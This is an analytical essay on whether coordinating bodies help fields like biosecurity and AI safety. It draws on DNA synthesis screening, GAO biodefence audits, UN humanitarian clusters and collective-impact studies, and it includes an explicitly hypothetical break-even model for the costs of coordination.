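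States spent years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have created an inspection body, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The United States argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. The objection has some merit, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use similar equipment. But states have also been slow to agree on much milder measures. Decisions need consensus, so any one government can block them. A working group set up in 2022 discussed new arrangements for reviewing scientific developments and for international cooperation, but still had no agreement on them at the end of 2024.

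More money would therefore help the unit only up to a point. With ten more staff, it could follow up on late declarations and help more governments that lack the expertise to write them. It still couldn't check the declarations of a government that wanted to hide something. Members of a voluntary body seldom give it the power to embarrass them, and these members are states with military secrets.

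### What the auditors found in Washington

Coordination might be easier inside one government, where everyone answers to the same president. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined coordination on biodefence, the protection of people, animals and crops from natural and deliberate biological threats. Its auditors can see records and question officials, so their reports are stronger evidence than a coordinating body's account of itself.

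In 2011 GAO reported that more than two dozen presidential appointees had some responsibility for biodefence, but no person or office was accountable for all of it. The health, agriculture, defence and homeland security departments each had their own programmes and budgets. Some division of labour makes sense, because a vet who watches for disease in cattle needs different skills from a doctor who stockpiles vaccines. GAO complained that nobody compared the programmes and decided where the next dollar would reduce the most risk.

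The government's 2018 biodefence strategy supplied the missing structure, a steering committee under the health secretary supported by staff from several agencies. GAO reviewed the first steps in February 2020 and thought that collecting information on all the agencies' activities in one place gave officials a real chance to find gaps. But the agencies had not clearly settled who would be responsible for what or how they would make joint decisions, particularly about moving resources between departments. A committee could identify a gap in animal surveillance, for example, but that wouldn't oblige any department to give up part of its budget to fill it.

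COVID-19 spread across the United States within weeks. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that agencies had repeatedly faced some of the same problems in earlier exercises and outbreaks, but had no routine way to track them across the government. In January 2022 GAO added the health department's leadership and coordination of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk federal programmes. In October 2022 a new strategy gave the White House the coordinating role.

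These reports show that much of the original problem remained after a coordinating structure was created, even though its members shared a government, a legal system and a budget process. A voluntary body for AI safety or biosecurity would have none of these, so it would find it even harder to get one organisation to pay for another's priority. The committee was still new when the pandemic began, however, and the reports can't show how the pandemic would have gone without it.

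### A young community on Slack

The people who recruit and train biosecurity specialists have no such committee. In early 2026 Abbey, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, asked for more programmes like those that had helped AI safety grow, in an EA Forum post titled *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*. Abbey thought biosecurity was probably now more neglected than AI safety at the margin, and recommended the same four kinds of defence as *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, from protective equipment to medical countermeasures. Newcomers can work on most of them without learning anything dangerous.

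The replies showed how informally the field shares information. One reader pointed to the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, which works only on building the field, and believed that Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team funded it or at least knew of it. Abbey acknowledged the mistake. If the reader was right about the funding, one team at a funder had overlooked a group that another team already funded. A directory might have helped, though talking to colleagues on the other team would have helped too.

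Grace, a member of the Hub, then described efforts to coordinate the existing organisers through meetings, a Slack workspace and shared documents. Grace had worked on this part-time for two to three years and full-time for about five months. Another reply listed student research programmes with biosecurity tracks in London, Oxford, Cambridge, Boston and several American universities, "vaguely managed" by a team at CEA. Its writer also invited people to a new field-building page on the Biosecurity Hub's Slack. Someone from the Oxford Biosecurity Group was collecting names for a database of potential leaders and, with three weeks still to go, had received nearly 40 applications to run local versions of an introductory course.

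Channels like these suit a field this small. Most of the organisers can know one another, and a person with a question can get an answer the same day without a formal body. But the information only reaches people who are already on Slack or happen to read the thread. Two people who replied felt that the field was missing something. One wanted more work in poorer countries, where a lack of disease surveillance gives local researchers few ways to enter the field, and suggested cheap pilots such as testing the air in schools and clinics.

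The other wanted a fifth priority, strategy, which covers choices such as whether a country tries to keep a disease out or only to slow its spread. This matters most to islands, which can close their borders more easily. The writer had already suggested this to Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team through its web forms before raising it in public. The team may have considered the idea and rejected it for good reasons, but with no open place to settle priorities, an outsider can't tell whether it did or never read the form.

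### The companies ask for a law

On 3 June 2026, 69 people published a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, two Nobel laureates in chemistry, former national security officials and prominent biosecurity researchers. Dozens more people signed later. NSCEB (2026) reported the letter in its newsletter. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), were the main organisers, according to GEN (2026), a biotechnology magazine that reprinted the text.

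FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls for rules requiring companies to check both orders and customers, and to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the check. The signatories also wanted the rules to cover makers of DNA synthesis machines, since a laboratory with its own machine doesn't need to place an order. They asked Congress to act in its current session and suggested that states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

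They also wrote that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign, and the signatories included Sayash Kapoor, who is known for his scepticism about AI hype. Most open letters about AI risk attract a broad group by leaving out the details, but here the details were already familiar because companies had been following a version of the rules for 17 years.

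The chair of the gene synthesis consortium, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, was among the original signatories. He signed as an individual, so his signature doesn't show that the members had agreed to ask for a law. The original signatories included eight people from companies that make DNA, all from Twist, Ansa or ATUM. Of the consortium's five founding companies, only ATUM had an executive on the original list, though a scientist from IDT signed later. Other companies may support the request without having signed.

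The signatories credited the consortium with developing safeguards and noted that many of the largest providers already screen. Gammack, who also signed, was blunter about its limits, arguing that voluntary cooperation can't protect an industry in which one company's failure undermines everyone else's work. The consortium could write a protocol and show that companies can follow it without going bankrupt, but it couldn't make a supplier join if that supplier was winning customers by staying out.

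Companies that already screen would benefit from the law because it would raise their competitors' costs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, as one of the challenges. Established suppliers could, for example, press for paperwork that only a large compliance department can handle. A free tool such as the Common Mechanism would reduce that danger, as would a rule under which companies are tested on whether they catch dangerous orders but can choose their own software. Commercial interest doesn't make the companies' request wrong, but lawmakers should also hear from small suppliers.

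At least one senator soon cited the letter, writing to the White House science office on 24 June about the risks of AI and synthetic DNA (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Senators Cotton and Klobuchar had a bill before the Senate, two representatives had a narrower one in the House, and California was considering its own. A newer federal policy covers government-funded research, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that only Congress can close the gap for other customers.

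An American law would still not cover suppliers that sell only in other countries. Hopkins expects that many foreign companies would adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. ChinaTalk proposes putting screening on the agenda of talks between the United States and China, arguing that it places little burden on AI developers and that neither government has strong reasons to oppose it.

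### What AI safety would find hard to copy

DNA screening has several features that made coordination easier. The table sets them beside the task of making advanced AI models safe.

| Feature | DNA screening | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | Five companies claimed most of the capacity in 2009; there are now more than 700 suppliers | Six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, plus xAI, Chinese developers and anyone who modifies an open model |
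| What they check | One order, before it ships | A model with countless uses, before and after release |
| What counts as dangerous | Starts from government lists of organisms and toxins | No agreed list, and strong disagreement about the gravest risks |
| What caution costs | Staff time, delays and some lost orders | Possibly months of delay and a lead over competitors |
| How they repair a flaw | Update the screening software | Each developer changes its own models; copies already downloaded stay as they were |

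The advantage people most often mention is biosecurity's small number of suppliers, which AI safety partly shares. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, far fewer than make DNA. AEI describes the DNA market as competitive and fragmented, so biosecurity is losing this advantage. The consortium was fortunate to start when five companies could plausibly speak for most of the market.

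The nature of the task matters more, because a DNA company sells a physical product that it can check against a list before shipping. Companies looking at the same order usually agree on whether it contains a gene from a banned virus, even if they disagree about the customer. In AI, two companies can run the same test on the same model and draw opposite conclusions about whether to release it, so a common protocol would first have to resolve that disagreement.

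The consortium's promise was also easier to keep, because turning away an occasional order hurts a DNA company much less than holding back its main product would hurt an AI company. Its record therefore gives little reason to expect AI companies to keep a voluntary promise to slow down. Even with the easier promise, enough suppliers stayed out that some of those who kept it asked for a law.

A DNA consortium can easily check its members by sending them test orders and seeing what they catch, but EBRC found no retesting after a company joined. An AI body could improve on this by writing regular tests into its membership rules from the start.

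The closest equivalents in AI are narrower than AI safety as a whole. When members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks, they confidentially share known flaws with others who can fix them, much as the team that repaired the screening software did. AI companies could also agree on how to verify biologists who want full access to models that refuse most questions about dangerous pathogens. DNA suppliers have questioned their customers for similar reasons for years, and assessing the answers still takes a good deal of judgement.

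## Do coordinating bodies reduce duplication or add overhead?

A coordinating body saves work overall only if it prevents more wasted effort than its staff and participants put into it. To test this, researchers would count duplicated projects before and after the body opened and record the hours staff and participants spent on it. They would also count duplicated projects over the same period among similar organisations that had no such body.

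The comparison matters because duplication can also fall when a funder gets better at spotting near-identical applications, or when a growing field spreads into new subjects. Duplication is also hard to measure, because researchers would have to ask both teams whether an overlap was wasteful, ideally before either had spent months on work it wanted to defend.

No coordinating body in AI safety or biosecurity seems to have published such figures, and there is no well-known independent study of the question. BlueDot's British interviewees described duplication without counting it, Green-Lowe gave only his impression of the American advocates' attempt, and the auditors of US biodefence looked mainly at who was responsible for what. A funder could get better evidence at little extra cost. If it planned to pay for coordinators in twenty countries, it could choose ten countries at random to start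 a year before the rest, and ask groups in all twenty to log any overlapping projects they find. Twenty countries should be enough to show a large effect, though not a small one.

### A break-even model

Until someone runs such a study, an arithmetic model can show how much a coordinating body would have to achieve. All the figures in the model are invented.

Twenty organisations form 190 possible pairs. If every pair held a half-hour call each month, the calls would take 2,280 hours of staff time a year, counting both people on each call. A hub would replace these 190 links with 20, one for each organisation. If each organisation sent one person to a two-hour monthly meeting, the meetings would take 480 hours a year. A full-time coordinator would add 1,700 hours, bringing the total to 2,180.

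The saving over 190 separate calls is mostly imaginary, since nobody would make them all. Without a hub, people talk to the few colleagues they already know and miss the rest. It is fairer to compare the cost of the hub with the work that people would otherwise waste. Suppose each duplicated project wastes 300 hours, about two months of one person's time. The number of duplicates that the body must prevent each year is then:

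(organisations × meetings a year × hours per meeting + coordinator's hours) ÷ hours saved per duplicate

The meeting alone takes 480 hours a year, and each avoided duplicate saves 300. It therefore breaks even at 1.6 avoided duplicates a year, so preventing two saves time overall. The staffed body takes 2,180 hours a year and would have to prevent eight. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

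| Assumption | Meeting alone | Meeting and coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2 | 8 |
| The meeting lasts 30 minutes | 1 | 7 |
| The coordinator works one day a week | 2 | 3 |
| Each duplicate wastes 1,000 hours | 1 | 3 |
| Each duplicate wastes 100 hours | 5 | 22 |
| Only one overlap in four leads anyone to change plans (number of overlaps the body must find) | 7 | 30 |
| Each representative spends a quarter of their working time on coordination | 29 | 34 |

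Shortening the meeting makes little difference once there is a full-time coordinator, because the coordinator accounts for 78% of the original cost. The hours saved per duplicate and people's willingness to change plans matter much more. Both depend on timing, as they did for the reader who asked Green-Lowe about transparency bills. Two teams that learn of each other in their first week can save nearly all of the 300 hours, but if they find out in their last week, they can save almost none. A coordinator who asks people what they are about to start will therefore probably save more work than one who catalogues what they have finished.

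If each of the twenty organisations starts four projects a year, preventing eight duplicates a year means preventing wasteful duplication in one project out of ten. That is plausible if many groups are writing introductory courses or commissioning polls, but less so if most of them do specialised research.

A staffed coordinating body is easier to justify in a larger network. With ten organisations, it must prevent seven duplicates among 45 pairs, or one for every six pairs. With forty, it must prevent nine among 780 pairs, or one for every 87. This advantage shrinks if the additional members do unrelated work. For example, a group that tests AI models for knowledge of how to make pathogens is unlikely to duplicate the work of a group that organises street protests.

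Coordinating bodies can also have benefits besides avoiding duplication. If the coordinator answers questions from 100 newcomers a year and saves each of them five hours of searching, the staffed body needs to prevent only six duplicates instead of eight. Persuading someone to fill an important gap could be worth far more. A joint request that helped to pass a good law might justify every hour in the model, but nobody knows how much a coordinator raises the chance of that, so advocates can make almost any body look worthwhile by guessing generously.

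Coordination can also cause harms that are easy to overlook. Some overlap is useful, and a coordinator will sometimes mistake a rival approach for a duplicate. If one team drops an approach that would have produced 1,000 hours' worth of progress, the loss cancels the savings from correctly preventing more than three duplicates.

### What the United Nations clusters saved and cost

Humanitarian aid provides the best evidence on duplication and meetings. Since 2005, the United Nations and its partners have grouped aid organisations into clusters by subject, such as health, shelter or water. Each cluster has a lead organisation that calls meetings and, in principle, fills any gap that nobody else will. Clusters had operated in 36 countries by November 2009.

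*Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007) covered the approach's first two years, drawing on interviews with more than 400 people, field research on Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and Uganda, and 334 responses to an online survey. Of the survey respondents, 68% said that organisations filled gaps better than in places without clusters. In northern Uganda, members of one cluster discovered that several organisations were running the same programmes in the same region, and agreed that one organisation would move its programme to an area that had none.

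That is what a coordinating body is for, but one incident can't show how often it happens. Many interviewees had also arrived too recently to remember how things worked before, so the researchers gave more weight to people who had been there longer. Outside the capital in Congo, they studied only South Kivu, where most people thought the system worked well.

*Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (Steets, Grünewald and colleagues, 2010) covers six countries, all of which had clusters, so there was no control group. The researchers considered using regions without clusters for comparison, but conditions varied too much between regions. Most of the aid workers they interviewed could name cases in which clusters had helped them find and avoid duplication. The evidence was clearest where a cluster kept a database, as some did for shelter in Haiti and the Palestinian territory and for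 education in Uganda. These databases also exposed people who had claimed the same help several times and teachers who weren't turning up for work.

Needs assessments, in which aid workers ask people what they lack, were harder to coordinate. People in Myanmar and Uganda said that several organisations had asked them the same or very similar questions. Clusters circulated the results, but organisations kept doing their own assessments because they had strong internal policies on assessments and relied on them to raise money and start work in new areas. Some joint assessments brought large groups of UN staff with heavy military escorts, which could intimidate the people they had come to help.

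This part of the evidence probably transfers best to AI safety. A think tank that commissions a poll can put its name on the results and show them to donors. If it relies on another group's poll, it saves money but has less to show. Telling it about the other poll doesn't remove the incentive to commission its own. A funder might remove that incentive by giving applicants credit for building on existing work.

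Steets and colleagues heard complaints in every country about the number of meetings and the time they took. The financial cost was small by comparison. Global appeals had raised more than $57 million for the clusters, and coordination in the Palestinian territory received over $4.6 million in 2009, each less than 1% of the relevant aid budget.

That percentage leaves out most of the participants' time. Steets and colleagues couldn't measure this time precisely, but people who regularly represented their organisations in clusters typically said that coordination took about a quarter of their time. When the model includes it, the staffed body must prevent 34 duplicates instead of eight. A large aid agency can spare a quarter of one employee's time, but in an organisation of five people that is 5% of all staff time.

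Small local charities were largely absent from the clusters, partly because they had too few staff to spare the time for meetings. Distance, language and not knowing about the meetings also kept them out. Most AI safety organisations are small, so a body that copied the clusters' meeting schedule might hear mainly from the few large institutes.

Stoddard and colleagues concluded that the clusters' benefits exceeded their costs, and Steets and colleagues thought that the benefits "slightly outweigh" the costs. Both teams judged this from interviews, documents and field observations rather than calculating it, and other people could have weighed the evidence differently. Steets and colleagues also pointed out that donors and agencies pay for coordination, while people in disaster areas are harmed when it is missing. Mengesha made a similar point about AI companies that prepare for emergencies.

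Duplicated aid is easier to find than duplicated research. If two charities are giving out tents in the same village, a map of aid projects will show it. Two research teams may describe the same question differently, or use similar terms for separate questions, so it takes an expert to tell whether their work overlaps.

AI safety also has few funders, so the same grant-maker may read two near-identical proposals and can introduce the applicants in one email, without a meeting or a new organisation. A coordinating body would add most where funders can't see the overlap, for example among volunteers or between projects not yet written up as proposals.

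The clusters' experience suggests that setting funding priorities should be kept separate from choosing who receives the money. In Congo, clusters at first helped decide how to divide a shared fund. This gave members a reason to take part and money to carry out their common plans, but it also damaged relations among them and led them to bargain over one another's projects, sometimes sacrificing quality. Under a later system, the clusters set priorities and criteria but no longer chose the recipients. An AI safety funder could likewise ask a coordinating body which gaps are most urgent without asking its members to divide the grants.

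### Does working together improve results?

A body can reduce duplication without improving anything that people outside it care about. In *Collaboration between local health and local government agencies for health improvement*, Hayes, Mann and colleagues (2012) tested whether joint work made people healthier. Their Cochrane review, a systematic review with strict rules for finding and judging studies, covered 16 studies. Seven were in the United Kingdom and the rest were elsewhere in Europe, North America, Israel and Australia, according to SUPPORT Summaries (2016).

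*The impacts of collaboration between local health care and non-health care organizations*, a later review of reviews, reports that in the combined results, people who received services from collaborating agencies had 1.04 times the risk of death of people in control groups (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17). The researchers found no detectable effect, since the data fit anything from an 8% fall in the risk to a 17% rise.

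Other research covered in *The impacts of collaboration between local health care and non-health care organizations* is barely more encouraging. A review of public-sector partnerships in targeted English communities found no evidence that they had improved the population's health. Among studies of shared funding between health and social services, most that measured health found no significant difference from usual care. An American review, however, found that community programmes could help change behaviour such as smoking.

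These results don't rule out large savings of time. The figures measure health, which depends on many things besides how agencies work together, and a partnership could have saved its staff hundreds of hours without reducing deaths. Participants may also see benefits that the figures don't capture. *Effective Partnerships Between Local Councils and Health Departments*, based on case studies in Sydney, calls the partnerships there "transformational" for the organisations involved. It credits formal agreements and jointly appointed staff, but case studies of this kind can't show what would have happened without them.

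Councils and health departments also have legal duties that they can't hand to each other, whereas two small non-profits can simply agree to merge their courses. Savings may therefore come more easily in AI safety. The health research is still a good reason not to count joint meetings and statements as results. Hayes and colleagues advise partners to agree on their goals, working methods and evaluation before they begin. Agreeing on evaluation is harder in AI safety, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a coordinating body has prevented. Its founders would have to use a less direct measure, such as how many groups changed their plans.

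Collective impact is closer to what people in AI safety have asked for. John Kania and Mark Kramer described it in 2011 as a way for different kinds of organisations to tackle a social problem together. The participants adopt a common agenda and measurements, and a separate "backbone" team supports them. In Provan and Kenis's terms, a backbone that only supports the participants is a network administrative organisation.

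Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues (2018), in *When Collective Impact Has an Impact*, studied 25 of these initiatives in the United States and Canada. They received more than 200 nominations and considered only initiatives that were over three years old and had clearly put at least two of the approach's five conditions into practice. They then visited eight sites, where they listed rival explanations for an improvement in the population or environment and checked how well the evidence supported each one.

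The Collective Impact Forum, which commissioned the study, reported in its summary that collective impact had "undoubtedly contributed" to the desired change at all eight sites. But the researchers had chosen those sites partly because the sites had already recorded a meaningful improvement, and initiatives that collapsed within three years were ineligible. The study is therefore evidence that collective impact can contribute to a success, but not of how often it does. Stachowiak and colleagues acknowledged that they had neither compared collective impact with other approaches nor tried to prove that it caused the improvements.

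Riehl, Henig and colleagues were more cautious in *Building Impact* (2019). After more than 290 interviews and observations at eight collective impact education initiatives, they concluded that the initiatives "show promise".

Many of these local projects had measurable goals. Stachowiak and colleagues visited one site that was trying to reduce teenage pregnancy in Milwaukee and another that was trying to reduce childhood obesity in San Diego County. An AI safety network would have no comparable measure, and its members might be spread over several continents, which would make it harder to meet in person. The study's minimum age of three years is more relevant to such a network. The researchers excluded younger initiatives because those were unlikely to have had much effect yet, so a funder who judges a new coordinating body after a one-year grant may be judging it too early.

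### Could funders save more time than coordinators?

Some overhead comes from funders, and a new body for grantees can do little about it. In 2005, donor and recipient governments signed the Paris Declaration on aid. Donors promised, among other things, to send joint missions, share analyses and use common procedures. This would let officials in poor countries spend less time on separate reports and delegations.

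An independent team led by Bernard Wood evaluated the Declaration in 2011, using studies of more than 20 recipient countries and 18 donor agencies. It found that the burden of managing aid had generally not become lighter, with some exceptions. The team had no comparable group of countries outside the agreement, so it couldn't isolate the agreement's effect. The OECD, whose members include most of the large donors, reported the same year that the signatories had met only one of 13 targets for 2010. The lack of improvement may therefore reflect donors' failure to keep their promises more than any failure of harmonisation itself.

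Private funders could adopt a common form more easily than government aid agencies. A government agency answers to its own parliament and auditors, who may insist on particular forms, but a foundation can usually accept another foundation's form. AI safety also has so few large funders that their staff could agree on one quickly.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the twenty organisations applies to three funders a year and spends 40 hours on each application, for a total of 2,400 hours. With a common form, each organisation might spend 40 hours on its first application and ten on adapting it for each of the other two funders. That would save 1,200 hours, the same as avoiding four duplicates, without adding any meetings.

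Funders who use a common application form may begin to adopt each other's opinions, which would make one assessor's mistake much more damaging. They can avoid this by assessing the answers separately. A common form also doesn't help volunteers who never apply for grants, so it replaces only part of what a coordinator does.

### How overhead grows

The clusters show several ways coordination can waste time, and some attempts to prevent this. No evaluator tested these remedies in isolation, so the evidence that they work is weaker than the evidence that the problems exist.

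Meetings add overhead when nobody uses them to decide anything. Steets and colleagues found that many clusters focused on procedure, especially in capital cities. Some meetings mainly gave information to lead agencies whose staff couldn't travel to the field for security reasons. The number of meetings tended to peak when clusters were new and level off after organisers merged some subgroups. Somalia was an exception, and health specialists there had nine different meetings to attend.

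Stoddard and colleagues recommend strict time limits, fewer subgroups and more time for decisions than for exchanging news. Meetings should end with a list of actions, each with a person responsible and a date for reporting back. In Uganda, organisers scheduled all the capital's cluster meetings in one week of each month, which left people free to visit the field in the other weeks. The evaluators thought good practice played a decisive part in whether clusters were useful. That is plausible, but skilled coordinators probably run good meetings and also get good results for other reasons.

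In the model, replacing the monthly meeting with a written update that takes 15 minutes to prepare would cut the members' time from 480 hours a year to 60, plus the time they spend reading. The organisers could then call a meeting only when members had something to settle. Members would lose the unplanned conversations that sometimes reveal an overlap, so the change would suit newcomers less than members who already know one another.

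Reporting is less visible than meetings but can take more time. If each of the twenty organisations spends three hours a month on a report for the coordinator, that takes 720 hours a year. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, sometimes made so many requests that clusters seemed to work for it instead of the other way round. In Congo, full-time national coordinators were far from the practical work and tended to add layers of bureaucracy.

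A coordinator can reduce this burden by collecting only information that someone has a definite plan to use. Stoddard and colleagues found that humanitarian workers often had no ready answer when asked how they would use a piece of information. The shelter and education databases suggest that reporting can be worthwhile when the data goes into a tool that finds duplicates, although the evaluators didn't record how long people spent entering it. A coordinator for AI safety could often write the database entries itself from newsletters and published grants, and ask each organisation only to correct its own.

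Measuring a body's usefulness also takes time. In at least three of the six countries that Steets and colleagues studied, people were already tired of both meetings and evaluations. The team had planned to collect baseline figures on the condition of people receiving aid, but dropped this partly because several clusters were working on something similar. For a small network, it could be enough to ask one or two questions about whether people changed their plans, like the question AISafety.com could ask users of its map.

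Overhead grows even faster when several bodies try to coordinate the same field. In many countries, the new clusters operated alongside older groups with similar tasks. The water cluster in Haiti held its meetings at the same time as relevant national meetings, so nobody could attend both. Steets and colleagues thought that international staff had few incentives to join existing groups and often didn't study them before starting clusters. People who start a body in AI safety have similar incentives, since donors are more likely to notice a new organisation than useful work inside an existing one.

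The obvious remedy is to build on existing bodies or merge overlapping ones. In the Palestinian territory, the water cluster grew out of an existing civil society forum, which the evaluators considered good practice. Uganda and Congo each combined food aid and agriculture in a single cluster, with very positive results, whereas Haiti and Myanmar kept them apart and had serious problems. This is the closest the evaluations come to comparing countries that used a remedy with countries that didn't, though the four also differed in many other ways. Makers of synthetic DNA could ask whether their three consortia all need separate meetings.

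Finally, a body can continue after it has stopped being useful. It may stop being useful because it succeeded, since members who met through it can then call one another directly. Suppose the staffed body in the model prevents eight duplicates in its first year but only three in its third. It saves 220 more hours than it uses in the first year, but uses 1,280 more than it saves in the third. Its staff may not notice, because they are still holding the same meetings and publishing the same newsletter.

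Most of the clusters that Steets and colleagues studied had no plan for closing or made one too late. Myanmar prepared its phase-out well, and officials in Uganda wrote local rules for merging, changing or closing clusters. The evaluators recommended both as models for other countries but didn't measure how much time or money either saved.

Before voting on whether to extend an AI safety body with a fixed end date, its members could check how many projects they had changed because of it and how many hours they had spent on it. If they voted to close it, they could keep the mailing list and directory and return the coordinator's unspent salary money to the funder.
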